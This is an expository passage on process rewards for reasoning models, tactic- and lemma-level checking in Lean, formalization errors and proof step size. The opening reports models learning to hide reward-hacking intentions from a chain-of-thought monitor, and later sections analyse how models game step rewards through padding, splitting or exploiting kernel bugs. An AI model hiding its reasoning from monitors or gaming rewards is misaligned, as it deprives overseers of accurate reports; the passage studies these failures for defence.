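OpenAI had reported similar behaviour in 2025. *CoT Monitoring* found that GPT-4o could detect reward hacking by reading the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model, on programming tasks. Adding such a monitor to the reward improved behaviour under light training pressure. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that, under enough pressure, the models learned to reason without revealing their intentions.

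Process rewards put pressure on written reasoning because they penalise some steps and reward others. A model can respond to a penalty for a wrong multiplication by multiplying correctly, or by leaving out the working and stating only the result. A strict verifier can reject a result without working, but a missing statement of intent is much harder to detect because a solution can be complete without one.

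### Which remedies still work if the model places the boundaries?

A fixed penalty for each step is easy to add, but its size is hard to choose. If the reward is the sum of step scores minus a penalty $c$ per step, the model gains from every step that scores above $c$. The empty steps in Gao and colleagues' example scored up to 0.98, so the penalty would have to be almost 1 to stop them. An honest but difficult step that scored 0.9 would then lower the reward, which would give the model a reason to merge it with another step or leave it out.

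Weighting each step by its length removes part of the incentive to split steps. If the four steps in the earlier example each contain 50 tokens, the three correct steps make up 75% of the text, and splitting them into nineteen pieces doesn't change that. The model could still raise the correct share by adding correct but useless sentences, or by splitting the wrong step so that only a few of its tokens count as wrong.

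Using the lowest step score as the reward needs no adjustment for splitting the reasoning into more steps, but it strongly rewards a model that sets its own step boundaries for hiding errors in long steps. This method therefore works better if the overseer divides the text into steps after the model has written it.

*Stepwise Penalization* takes most of this control away from the model by starting a new step at the first line break after a set number of tokens. It also penalises solutions that are longer than the median correct one, and puts most of the penalty on the steps that contributed least. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this cut the length of the reasoning by 56% and raised average accuracy across six tests from 42.3% to 46.5%. The method subtracts an average from each step's reward, which can make the total depend on the number of steps. But the number of steps depends mostly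 on the length of the text, so the model can't change it much by moving boundaries.

Of these formulas, only the value-change reward keeps the same total both when steps are split and when they are merged. But if a learned model provides the final estimate, a solution can earn reward by looking promising, as the polite replies did under PURE. The intermediate estimates also need care, because training can credit each step separately. The MONA experiments showed that an estimate based on rollouts can reward an early action for setting up a later hack.

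Replacing the final estimate with a check of the answer closes the first gap, but it turns the total into an outcome reward. The total is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus a starting value that is the same for every attempt at the problem. Spreading this reward over the steps may help the model learn faster, but a solution that reaches the right answer through a false step still gets the same total as a sound one.

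This is acceptable if the overseer cares only about answers. An overseer who also wants the reasoning to be right has to base rewards on verdicts about the steps, and must then keep control of where each step begins and ends.

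## What does checking every tactic in a proof assistant catch?

A proof assistant checks proofs with fixed rules instead of a trained verifier. In Lean, the tactic is the natural unit to judge. Lean's grammar sets where each tactic ends, and Lean reports which tactics fail. The model still determines how much of the proof each tactic handles.

### From tactics to a proof term

A Lean proof starts with a goal, which is a statement to prove together with the assumptions available. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs* chapter, a tactic can fail, close the goal, or replace it with one or more subgoals. Proving all the subgoals proves the original goal.

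The commands that the user sees are only an outline. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* chapter describes how Lean turns them into a full proof:

1. The parser turns the text into a syntax tree.
2. Elaboration runs the tactics and builds a proof term, an expression in Lean's small core language that contains the complete argument. It also records the goals at each point and any errors.
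3. The kernel, a small program, checks every inference in the proof term and confirms that the term proves the stated theorem.

*Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that tactics don't need to be trusted, because even the most complicated one must produce a term that the kernel accepts. A bug in a tactic can cause a confusing error message, but it can't make Lean accept a false theorem as long as the kernel is correct. Rocq, another proof assistant, separates tactics from its kernel in the same way.

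### One rewrite or a long search

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, give a three-tactic proof that moving the line y = −3x + 5 down by 3 units produces y = −3x + 2. In ordinary notation, it runs as follows:

| Tactic | Goal afterwards | What the tactic does |
|---|---|---|
| `intro x` | y(x) − 3 = −3x + 2 | Takes an arbitrary x |
| `rw [h]` | (−3x + 5) − 3 = −3x + 2 | Replaces y(x) with its formula |
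| `ring` | None | Rearranges both sides until they match |

The second tactic makes a single substitution, while the third runs a general procedure for algebra. Other tactics do much more in one command. `linarith` can get from the student's equation, 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5, to x = 11. `nlinarith` also multiplies known inequalities together and searches the results for a combination that proves the goal.

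Even the number of steps in the short proof depends on how they are counted. Lean's record of it has four entries, because the `h` inside `rw [h]` gets its own entry with the same goals before and after. A reward given for each entry would count that substitution twice.

The size of the tactics doesn't affect whether a completed proof is sound, because the kernel checks every inference in the proof term, whether one powerful tactic or fifty small ones produced it. Longer proofs don't cause more false alarms either, because the kernel applies fixed rules and accepts any valid term, given enough time and memory.

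Smaller tactics make it easier to locate the error when a proof fails. If the student's solution were a single `linarith` command claiming x = 7, Lean would report one error for the whole solution. Lean would report the error at 3x − 2 = 2x + 5 if each line were a separate claim. Its messages can be even more specific. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, the message gives the line, the faulty argument, its type and the expected type.

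A failed tactic doesn't prove that the claim is false, though. `linarith` fails on x² ≥ 0, which is true for every real number, because it handles only linear arithmetic. When a large automated tactic fails, it's hard to tell whether the claim was false or the search was too weak.

### Errors in the kernel

The guarantee depends on the kernel, and several kernel bugs were reported in 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) release notes describe one that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted, true or false. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) release notes list further fixes. An OpenAI agent had produced two working exploits for one of the bugs. An independent checker called nanoda caught both, but it accepted a false proof based on another of the bugs.

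Using smaller tactics doesn't protect against such bugs, but running additional checkers does. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports 36 checkers in a public collection and describes building one with a formal proof of its correctness. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that the kernel accepted all 175,187 of the proof's modules within hours. The checker Nanoda checked the full exported proof in less than 28 minutes.

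### Turning tactic errors into rewards

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, use Lean's reports in place of a process reward model. A language model writes four complete proofs of each theorem, without any reasoning in ordinary language. Let $g(Y)$ be 1 if Lean accepts proof $Y$ and 0 otherwise, and let $j$ be the position of the first tactic with an error. The score for tactic $T_k$ is

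$$\varphi(Y, T_k) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g(Y) = 1 \\ -0.05 & \text{if } g(Y) = 0 \text{ and } k < j \\ -0.1 & \text{if } g(Y) = 0 \text{ and } k \ge j \end{cases}$$

Even a valid tactic gets a small penalty if the proof fails. This is a sensible precaution because Lean's `skip` tactic does nothing and always succeeds. Rewarding every valid tactic would encourage step inflation, as rewarding every approved sentence did.

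The last line of the formula is first-error propagation, which counts every tactic after the first failed one as failed too. Kim and Yun reason that the model wrote those later tactics as a continuation of an invalid proof. This rule is stricter than the one used for the student's algebra, where x − 2 = 5 passes because it follows from the line above.

The rule is also stricter than Lean's own reporting. Lean can recover from some errors by treating an unproved goal as proved and continuing. If a proof splits into two separate cases and only the first fails, Lean may find no errors in the second, but the rule marks every tactic in the second case as failed.

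Training then combines the tactic scores with an outcome reward. If $\bar g$ is the share of the four proofs that Lean accepts and $\sigma_g$ the standard deviation of their results, token $t$ of proof $Y_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{g(Y_i) - \bar g}{\sigma_g} + \mathbf{1}[t \text{ is the first token of } T_k]\,\big(\varphi(Y_i, T_k) - \bar g\big)$$

The first part applies to every token, and the second only to the first token of each tactic. That token usually begins the tactic's name, so it reflects the choice between, say, searching for a proof with `nlinarith` and first stating an intermediate claim with `have`.

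Suppose Lean accepts one of the four proofs, so $\bar g$ is 0.25. The second part is then 0.75 for each tactic in the accepted proof. In a failed proof, it is −0.30 for tactics before the first error and −0.35 from the error onwards. These two values differ by only 0.05, so the tactic score mostly repeats the outcome of the whole proof.

Checking every tactic adds more when all four proofs fail. The model then learns nothing from the outcome rewards, because they are identical, but the tactic scores still penalise failed tactics twice as much as valid ones.

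Kim and Yun stop Lean after 15 seconds and give every tactic a score of 0 if the check hasn't finished. This is slightly better than a tactic scores in an ordinary failed proof, so the model has a small incentive to write tactics that run too long. The limit also has to leave time for slow but valid tactics. In tests of limits from 5 to 30 seconds, 5 gave the worst results because even fairly simple proofs often timed out.

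### Which gains exceed the noise?

Kim and Yun trained two models with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 theorems. They tested them on MiniF2F, a set of 244 competition problems, and ProofNet, 186 problems from undergraduate textbooks. A model solves a problem if Lean accepts at least one of its sampled proofs. With 64 samples per problem, the percentages solved were:

| Model and test | Before training | Outcome only | Tactic only | Combined |
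|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, MiniF2F | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 57.9 ± 0.5 | 56.8 ± 0.6 | 59.2 ± 0.5 |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 19.1 ± 0.4 | 19.0 ± 0.3 | 17.9 ± 0.8 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, MiniF2F | 57.2 ± 0.2 | 57.4 ± 0.4 | 57.8 ± 1.0 | 57.8 ± 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 17.7 ± 0.0 | 17.6 ± 0.8 | 17.6 ± 0.3 | 18.5 ± 0.3 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. A reasonable test is whether two scores differ by more than twice their combined standard deviation, $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$. By that test, combined training improved STP-Lean on MiniF2F and DeepSeek-Prover on ProofNet. It also improved STP-Lean on ProofNet with 32 samples, from 17.2 ± 0.0 to 18.6 ± 0.3. In the other five comparisons of models before and after combined training, the differences are too small to distinguish from noise.

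Comparing combined training with outcome-only training is more important because it isolates the effect of the tactic scores. With 32 samples, combined training scored 0.8 to 1.4 points higher in all four comparisons. With 64 samples, it scored higher in three and tied in one. None of these eight differences passes the test. The largest relative to its noise is STP-Lean's 1.3-point gain on MiniF2F with 64 samples, or about three problems.

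The consistent direction suggests a real but small benefit. The results come from only two models, so they are weaker evidence than eight independent experiments would be. The standard deviations also appear to measure variation between test runs of the same trained model, and results from a second training run could differ by more.

Training on tactic scores alone was no better than outcome-only training overall. These scores still depend heavily on outcomes, because every tactic in an accepted proof scores 1.

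### What happened when parts of the method changed

Kim and Yun repeated the STP-Lean experiment, changing one part at a time. A dagger marks scores that differ from the full method's by more than twice the combined standard deviation.

| Version | MiniF2F, 32 samples | MiniF2F, 64 samples | ProofNet, 32 samples | ProofNet, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 57.1 ± 0.8 | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 18.6 ± 0.3 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
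| No first-error propagation | 56.4 ± 0.9 | 58.2 ± 0.7 | 17.4 ± 0.3† | 18.3 ± 0.3 |
| Success rate not subtracted from tactic scores | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 57.4 ± 0.7† | 17.9 ± 0.3 | 18.3 ± 0.5 |
| −0.1 for every tactic in a failed proof | 57.7 ± 0.2 | 58.7 ± 0.8 | 17.6 ± 0.6 | 18.1 ± 0.6 |
| −0.5 from the first error onwards | 57.0 ± 0.4 | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 17.6 ± 0.3† | 18.6 ± 0.8 |
| Credit on all tokens | 56.3 ± 0.6 | 57.8 ± 0.7 | 18.1 ± 0.8 | 18.1 ± 0.8 |
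| Credit on the last token | 56.7 ± 0.9 | 57.5 ± 0.6† | 17.2 ± 0.0† | 17.7 ± 0.5† |
| Credit on the first token and the most uncertain tenth | 56.4 ± 0.2 | 57.1 ± 0.5† | 17.9 ± 0.8 | 18.5 ± 0.3 |

The strongest result is that putting the credit on the last token of each tactic was clearly worse in three of the four columns. Spreading it over all tokens scored lower in every column, but never by enough to rule out chance. First-error propagation has one clear result in its favour, but this means little on its own, because chance alone would produce one or two daggers among the table's 28 comparisons.

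The version that gives −0.1 to every tactic in a failed proof is the most informative about step-level checking. It uses Lean's tactic boundaries but ignores where the error occurred, so the scores it gives tactics depend only on whether the whole proof passed. On MiniF2F, it did about as well as the full method, so the gains there may come mostly from giving extra weight to the choice of tactic rather than from locating errors. On ProofNet, the full method scored about one point higher, which is within the noise.

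Kim and Yun also tried crediting each tactic with the rewards of the tactics after it, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. With 64 samples, this clearly reduced the MiniF2F score, to 57.5 ± 0.2.

Giving every tactic in an accepted proof a positive score could still encourage padding. One of the starting model's proofs already ends with nine repetitions of a command that has nothing left to act on. Average response length stayed stable during training, which is evidence that padding didn't increase much, although a model could write more tactics without writing more text.

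### Rewarding short, automated or efficient proofs

Ji and colleagues used Lean's records differently, rewarding accepted proofs for features of their tactics. They compared the results with those from a reward based only on whether the proof succeeded. Their starting model, Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, solved 63.1% of MiniF2F with 32 samples.

| Reward | MiniF2F |
|---|---|
| Success or failure only | 68.4% |
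| Plus tactic count | 69.2% |
| Plus automation | 68.0% |
| Plus goal reduction | 67.2% |

The differences from the plain reward are two more problems solved, one fewer and three fewer. The paper gives no error bars for this comparison, and differences this small could easily be noise. The tactic-count result is also hard to interpret because the text describes a preference for proofs with fewer tactics, but the published formula adds the count to the reward, which would favour proofs with more.

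The automation reward assigns each tactic a fixed value based on its power and averages these values over the proof. `ring` and `linarith` have high values, so a model can raise its average by leaving out simple steps, even if those steps would make the proof easier to find.

Goal reduction compares the number of open goals before and after each tactic:

$$R = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{g^{\text{after}}}{g^{\text{before}}}\right)$$

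In the proof about the line, `intro x` and `rw [h]` each leave one goal open and score 0, even though they prepare the goal for `ring`, which closes it and scores 1. A tactic that splits "A and B" into two easier goals also scores 0. The number of open goals is a poor measure of progress because it doesn't reflect how hard each goal is.

Lean's error messages were more useful as information for the model. Ji and colleagues trained it to read the message after a failed proof and write a corrected version. One round of correction raised the share of problems solved from 64.7% to 68.4%, or about nine more problems, though some of that gain may come from having a second attempt. A version built on the stronger DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B improved from 75.4% to 76.6%, and further rounds didn't help.

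### Valid tactics that lead nowhere

Lean accepts a tactic if proving the subgoals it leaves would prove the original goal. It doesn't check whether those subgoals are provable. Suppose the goal is to show that a whole number n is either 0 or at least 1. The tactic `left` chooses the first option and leaves the goal n = 0. Lean accepts this because a proof of n = 0 would prove the original goal, but n could be 5, so the proof can't be completed from there.

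Kim and Yun found a longer example in their model's output. One olympiad problem is to find all functions f on the integers that satisfy f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for every a and b. The model substituted nine pairs of small numbers, simplified the results and called `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic on integers. `omega` failed because it can't reason about an unknown function.

The substitutions were correct, so they got the milder score of −0.05, and only `omega` and the tactics after it got −0.1. By these scores, the error is at `omega`, but the mistake was the plan. With smaller tactics, Lean would accept more valid steps without revealing that mistake. An estimate of the chance of finishing the proof could reveal it, but Kim and Yun's fixed scores don't measure that chance. Kim and Yun present the link to potential-based shaping as an interpretation and don't claim that its guarantee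 applies.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks a proof against the formal statement it receives. If someone makes the student's slip while translating the problem into Lean, the assumption becomes 3x − 2 = 2x + 5, and `linarith` proves x = 7. Every tactic is valid, so the kernel correctly accepts the proof, even though x = 7 is the wrong answer to the original problem.

The *Validating a Lean Proof* chapter of the Lean Language Reference therefore treats whether a theorem has a valid proof as a separate question from what its statement means. For proofs from untrusted sources, including unreviewed AI-generated ones, it recommends writing the statement in a separate trusted file. A program called comparator then confirms that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement. *ProofGate*, an audit of AI-written Lean proofs, also checks the proof separately from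 how well the formal statement matches the intended problem.

The certification of the Riemann hypothesis proof followed the same division. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the formal statement was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that the 17 million lines proved exactly that statement. The kernel and other checkers could check the proof mechanically, but people who understood both the mathematics and the formal language had to decide that the statement expressed Riemann's conjecture.

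## What changes when a proof is checked lemma by lemma?

Unlike a tactic, which is a command that only works or fails in Lean, a lemma is a claim that can also be true or false. Provers use lemmas to plan a proof before finishing it. They state the intermediate claims, mark each missing proof with `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts with a warning, and check that the final result follows from those claims. This outline is called a proof sketch, and filling its gaps completes the proof.

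The student's algebra makes a short one:

```
theorem answer (x : ℝ) (h : 3 * (x - 2) = 2 * x + 5) : x = 7 := by
  have expand : 3 * x - 2 = 2 * x + 5 := by sorry
  linarith
```

Lean accepts the last line because x = 7 follows from the lemma `expand`, but the lemma doesn't hold because it contains the student's mistake. Once someone corrects the lemma to 3x − 6 = 2x + 5 and the answer to 11, the final `linarith` works unchanged.

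An accepted sketch is weak evidence on its own. The false lemma here contradicts the original equation, and anything follows from a contradiction, so `linarith` would also accept x = 100. A sketch whose only lemma restates the theorem also passes, although the whole proof is still to be done.

Proving the negation of a lemma shows that the lemma is false, whereas a failed tactic or a gap that a prover can't fill does not. *Ax-Prover* (2025) describes a system that did this for a whole problem, proving the negation of the formal statement after identifying the statement as faulty. The same test would expose the bad tactic `left` in the earlier example, since the goal it leaves, n = 0, isn't true of every whole number.

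Dividing a proof into lemmas also shows which work survives a change of plan. *LeanArchitect* (2026) presents a tool that records which lemmas each proof relies on. In its example, a proof that a + b = b + a uses two lemmas, 0 + a = a and (a + 1) + b = (a + b) + 1. The first has a proof, but the second doesn't yet. If the second turned out to be wrong, the first would be unaffected. The tool also lets a writer declare that an unfinished proof will use a particular lemma. Lean doesn't check this declaration until someone writes the proof, so an arrow in a diagram of the plan may only show which lemma the writer intends to use.

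### From sketches to blueprints

*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022) introduced the method for language models, using the proof assistant Isabelle. A person or a model drafts a proof in ordinary language, a model turns the draft into a formal sketch, and automated provers fill the gaps. The draft can contain errors as long as it helps produce a good sketch. One problem in the paper is to show that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. A sketch could start with 28(a − 5/28)² ≥ 0, expand this to 28a² − 10a + 25/28 ≥ 0, and finish with the fact that 25/28 is less than 1. The draft supplies the idea of completing the square, and each gap is a routine calculation. With sketches, the automated prover solved 39.3% of competition problems, up from 20.9%.

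DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released in 2025, used lemmas mainly to create training data. A large general model wrote Lean sketches, and a smaller prover filled the gaps. The developers then trained a model on the assembled proofs to write complete proofs in a single pass. Early in reinforcement learning, they also rewarded it for including the lemmas it had planned.

*Seed-Prover* (2025) kept the lemmas separate when solving problems too. Unlike a fact proved inside a larger proof, a separate lemma can be used anywhere, so the system could combine lemmas from different attempts at a problem. The list of proved and unproved lemmas also gave a rough measure of progress.

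The strongest systems of 2026 add ways to revise the plan. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) starts from a blueprint, a graph of definitions and lemmas leading to the target theorem. It alternates between proving the lemmas and redesigning the whole graph. *MechMath* (2026) instead writes a full proof first, then replaces the blocks that fail with `sorry`, proves each as a separate problem and puts the results back. In one olympiad proof, the prover added two claims between the sixth and seventh steps of the informal plan because the logic there was incomplete.

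### Better search or better error detection?

Like smaller tactics, lemmas don't make Lean's verdict on a finished proof any more reliable. They help because they save correct work. Suppose a proof needs $m$ lemmas and each attempt at a lemma succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The average number of lemma attempts is

$$\frac{m}{p^m}\ \text{ if every failure means starting again}, \qquad \frac{m}{p}\ \text{ if each proved lemma is kept}$$

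With ten lemmas and a success rate of one half for each, retrying the whole proof until every lemma succeeds takes 10,240 lemma attempts on average, compared with 20 when each lemma is checked and retried separately. The calculation assumes that the plan is right and that every lemma is true. It also suggests that a model could get the same reduction without prescribed lemmas, by editing one file and keeping the parts that already work.

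*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea. Its system gives a language model a Lean file to edit, shows it the errors and open goals after every edit, and keeps it working until a validator accepts the proof or the money runs out. Every so often, a second model condenses the history into a summary of what has worked and failed. The system doesn't tell the model to plan or to write lemmas.

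The comparison systems, unlike the one being tested, prescribe a way of working. OpenGauss instructs a coding agent to plan, prove and review, and to extract helper lemmas when it gets stuck. The code of MerLean and AlphaProof Nexus enforces planning, decomposition or separate agent roles. The two systems in each row use the same language model, although AlphaProof Nexus also calls a specialised prover.

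| Problems | Model | Prescribed workflow | h1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench, 672 undergraduate competition problems | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Goedel-Architect, best of four runs: 597 solved, $1.47 per problem | 598 solved, $1.08 per problem |
| FormalQualBench, 23 doctoral-level theorems | Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenGauss: 8 solved | 8 solved, best of four runs |
| FormalQualBench | Claude Opus 4.7 | MerLean: 10 solved | 9 solved |
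| Five open problems posed by Paul Erdős | Gemini 3.1 Pro | AlphaProof Nexus: 76% of attempts, $317 per success | 82.5% of attempts, $121 per success |

The workflows kept a small advantage in some cases. AlphaProof Nexus solved a sixth Erdős problem, on which all sixteen h1 attempts ended when Lean timed out. But Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model in the same simple loop, solved 13 of the 23 doctoral-level theorems, more than MerLean had with Opus 4.7.

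Prescribed lemmas looked more necessary than they are because they had been compared with weak baselines. Goedel-Architect's baseline without a blueprint solved 54.5% of a sample of PutnamBench problems, with 32 attempts at each problem. Using the same model, h1 solved 89% of the full set with one attempt at each.

A second comparison is a closer test of the value of saved work. AxProverBase, another simple system, rewrites the complete proof after each round of feedback. With the same model and a $20 limit per problem, it solved 18 of 100 Putnam problems, while h1 solved 69. Even without its tools for searching the library and testing fragments, h1 solved 49. Invalid library imports explain some of the gap, since they stopped 42% of AxProverBase's failed compilations.

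These results show that strong models can often decide for themselves where to divide a proof, not that lemmas are useless, since a model in h1 can write as many as it likes. Earlier results were also mixed. *Aristotle* (2025), which describes a system that builds proofs one step at a time, notes that step-by-step and whole-proof systems had taken turns leading the benchmarks for two years. It counts Seed-Prover as a whole-proof system, despite its lemmas, because Seed-Prover writes a full proof and then revises it.

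Prescribed lemmas are more clearly useful in projects too large for one file. Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that such projects need parallel agents that share intermediate results, which h1 doesn't support. Each agent needs an exact statement of what the others will prove, and lemmas provide it.

### Thirty-four problems in a famous proof

The largest such project of 2026 was the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a complete Lean proof of 43.1 million lines. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, contains the blueprint the agents started from, with statements drawn from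 the published literature. The finished proof has 2.05 million declarations (individual definitions and results), about one for every 21 lines.

Most of the errors the work exposed in the literature were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing assumptions. Another 34 were noteworthy departures that Axiom had to resolve, about one per 440 pages of the original. A major theorem had depended on these articles for decades, and specialists had read them closely.

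The most serious problem was in the 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps show that no group is missing from the list. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion the proof depends on. The theorem is true, and Axiom proved it in a different way.

As in the student's sketch, though on a far larger scale, a false lemma broke the proof but the theorem still held. The rest of the classification uses only the theorem's statement, so that work could stand while Axiom replaced the proof. A grader giving one verdict on the whole 1986 proof would have been right to fail it, but that verdict alone would have left every result that depends on the theorem in doubt.

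Lemmas can also remain useful after the project that produced them ends. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a 16-million-line library that covers a standard reference on algebraic geometry and lets people and AI agents import results into new proofs.

### What people still have to read

People still have to check the statement, the definitions it uses and the axioms the proof assumes. A longer proof adds little to that reading.

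| Theorem | Length of the Lean proof | Where its statement gets its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines, later 76,000 | Definitions already in Mathlib |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million lines | About 5,600 lines of new definitions |
| Hodge conjecture | No proof yet | More than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib |

The last two counts of definitions come from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. As of November 2026, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. The strongest evidence that the statement is right was that Axiom's code proves it, since a wrongly defined group would probably make the statement false and therefore unprovable. That argument doesn't cover mistakes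 that make the statement too weak. For example, if one definition let in too many groups, it would be easier to prove the list complete.

The Riemann hypothesis was the easier case because its formal statement was written well before a proof existed, so nobody could have shaped the statement to suit the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports the work that added this statement to Mathlib. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that a team at Anthropic posted a version of the proof of about 76,000 lines five days after the original, along with a more readable one of 300,000 lines. The short version is less than a two-hundredth of the original length, but the theorems' statements are identical in all three versions, so someone who had checked them once had nothing new to check.

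The Lean proof is complete, but understanding it is a separate task, and the explanations written for people were still sketches. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components, isolates one hard estimate about prime numbers, and uses Lean to confirm that the hypothesis follows if the estimate holds. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers is 265 pages long and rests on thirteen unproved assumptions.

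Checking the axioms takes the least reading, because Lean can list every unproved assumption behind a theorem, including any leftover `sorry`. Without this check, anyone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis by declaring it an axiom. Sutherland found that the Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which most of Mathlib also relies on.

### Valid proofs of the wrong theorem

Some mistakes in a statement become apparent because they make it impossible to prove. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and no proof of it will pass.

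A mistake in formalizing a problem is more dangerous when the flawed statement can still be proved. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a problem about a repeating sequence with smallest period N. The formal version required that no number below N be a period. In Lean, every sequence counts as having period 0, so no positive N could meet this condition. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and a prover could derive any conclusion, including the required one, in a few words. Such a proof would be valid but would not solve the original problem.

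They also report that the prover Aristotle found a valid proof of a formal version of Erdős problem 124, but that this version was weaker than the intended problem. Translators can weaken a problem in small ways. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) lists, among other faults, asking for a proof about non-negative numbers when the original problem concerns all real numbers.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and for 398 of these the software proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample. Many variants share problems, so the counts don't give an error rate.

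Careful people make such mistakes too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that its team formalised by hand and reviewed, 11 of which AI audits later found to contain mistakes. In another 7, the published papers had omitted necessary assumptions, mostly trivial ones. The same work reports that a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, mostly of research conjectures, had received 511 corrections by October 2026. Moalla and colleagues' system found several faulty statements in that collection by disproving them. One was a version of the Poincaré conjecture, which was proved in 2003, with an assumption missing.

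A gap that stays open in a proof can be a sign that the statement is false. In the project behind *AI4SLT* (2026), three false statements survived repeated review by AI. The agent kept leaving gaps, marked `sorry`, in the proofs and proposing larger rewrites until a person built counterexamples. The paper recommends rechecking the statement whenever a gap persists.

Even when the statement is correct, the written argument may be unsound. A model may repair a flaw in a proof while translating it into Lean, as MechMath's prover did by adding two claims. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written one. The formal theorem doesn't depend on the written proof, but an overseer can't rely on the Lean proof to tell whether the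 written reasoning is right.

Sometimes the formal code covers only part of a paper. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Xena counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise. In one paper, on a conjecture open since 1960, the main theorem in the code is a corollary from the paper's fifth section.

### How large may a step be for a human reader?

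People who read proofs have no fixed rule for how large a step should be, and they were arguing about this long before language models wrote proofs.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed writing proofs as hierarchies in *How to Write a Proof* (1995). Every step has its own proof made of smaller steps, so a reader can follow the top level and read the smaller steps only where something seems doubtful. He advised expanding a proof until the lowest steps are obvious, then going one level further.

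The extra level came from Lamport's experience. He had once expanded a half-page textbook proof of the Schröder–Bernstein theorem, a basic result about the sizes of sets, and found after five pages that it was wrong. About twenty years later he reread the original and saw nothing wrong with it. He then began rewriting it in his structured style and found the error again within minutes. This is one anecdote, and he had reason to suspect an error the second time. But the reader and the proof stayed the same, so it is a cleaner comparison of step sizes than many experiments with language models offer. The classification project applied the same kind of rewriting to 15,000 pages of proof.

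Martin Davis wanted a definition of "obvious" that a computer could apply, and in 1981 he proposed that an inference is obvious if it uses each general premise for at most one particular case. Suppose 0 is on a list, and we have the rule "if n is on the list, so is n + 1". It is obvious that 1 is on the list, because showing this takes one use of the rule. Showing that 2 is on the list takes two uses, so the writer has to state the result for 1 first. Piotr Rudnicki (1987) defined his own class of obvious inferences, intended for proof checkers that teach logic and mathematics, and gave a procedure for recognising them.

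Such definitions make step size measurable by counting logical operations, but they don't account for what the reader knows. Expanding (x + 1)(x + 2) uses the distributive law more than once, though most people who have finished school algebra would do it in one line.

In studies from around 2009, Marvin Schiller and Christoph Benzmüller asked experienced mathematics tutors whether proof steps were too small, too large or appropriate, then used machine learning to find rules that predicted the answers. The rules could take into account how many basic inferences a step combined and which concepts the student had already mastered. The same step could therefore be too large for a beginner and too small for a student further on in the course.

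## How do analysts of human skill decide when to stop dividing a task?

A tutor marking a written proof can see its steps, but people who use task analysis to study skilled work often have to find steps in something nobody has written down, such as flying an aircraft or opening a patient's airway. Early industrial engineers listed and timed a worker's movements, which suited repetitive jobs. According to Annett's *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (2003), automation had replaced much of the physical effort with monitoring and deciding by the 1950s, so a list of movements no longer captured what an operator had to get right.

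### Goals, plans and a rule for stopping

Hierarchical task analysis, which John Annett, Keith Duncan and others developed in the 1960s, starts from goals instead of movements. The analyst redescribes each goal as a set of subgoals and adds a plan for when to pursue each one. The subgoals must cover the whole goal without overlapping. A plan may be a fixed sequence, a rule for choosing between subgoals, or an instruction to pursue several at once.

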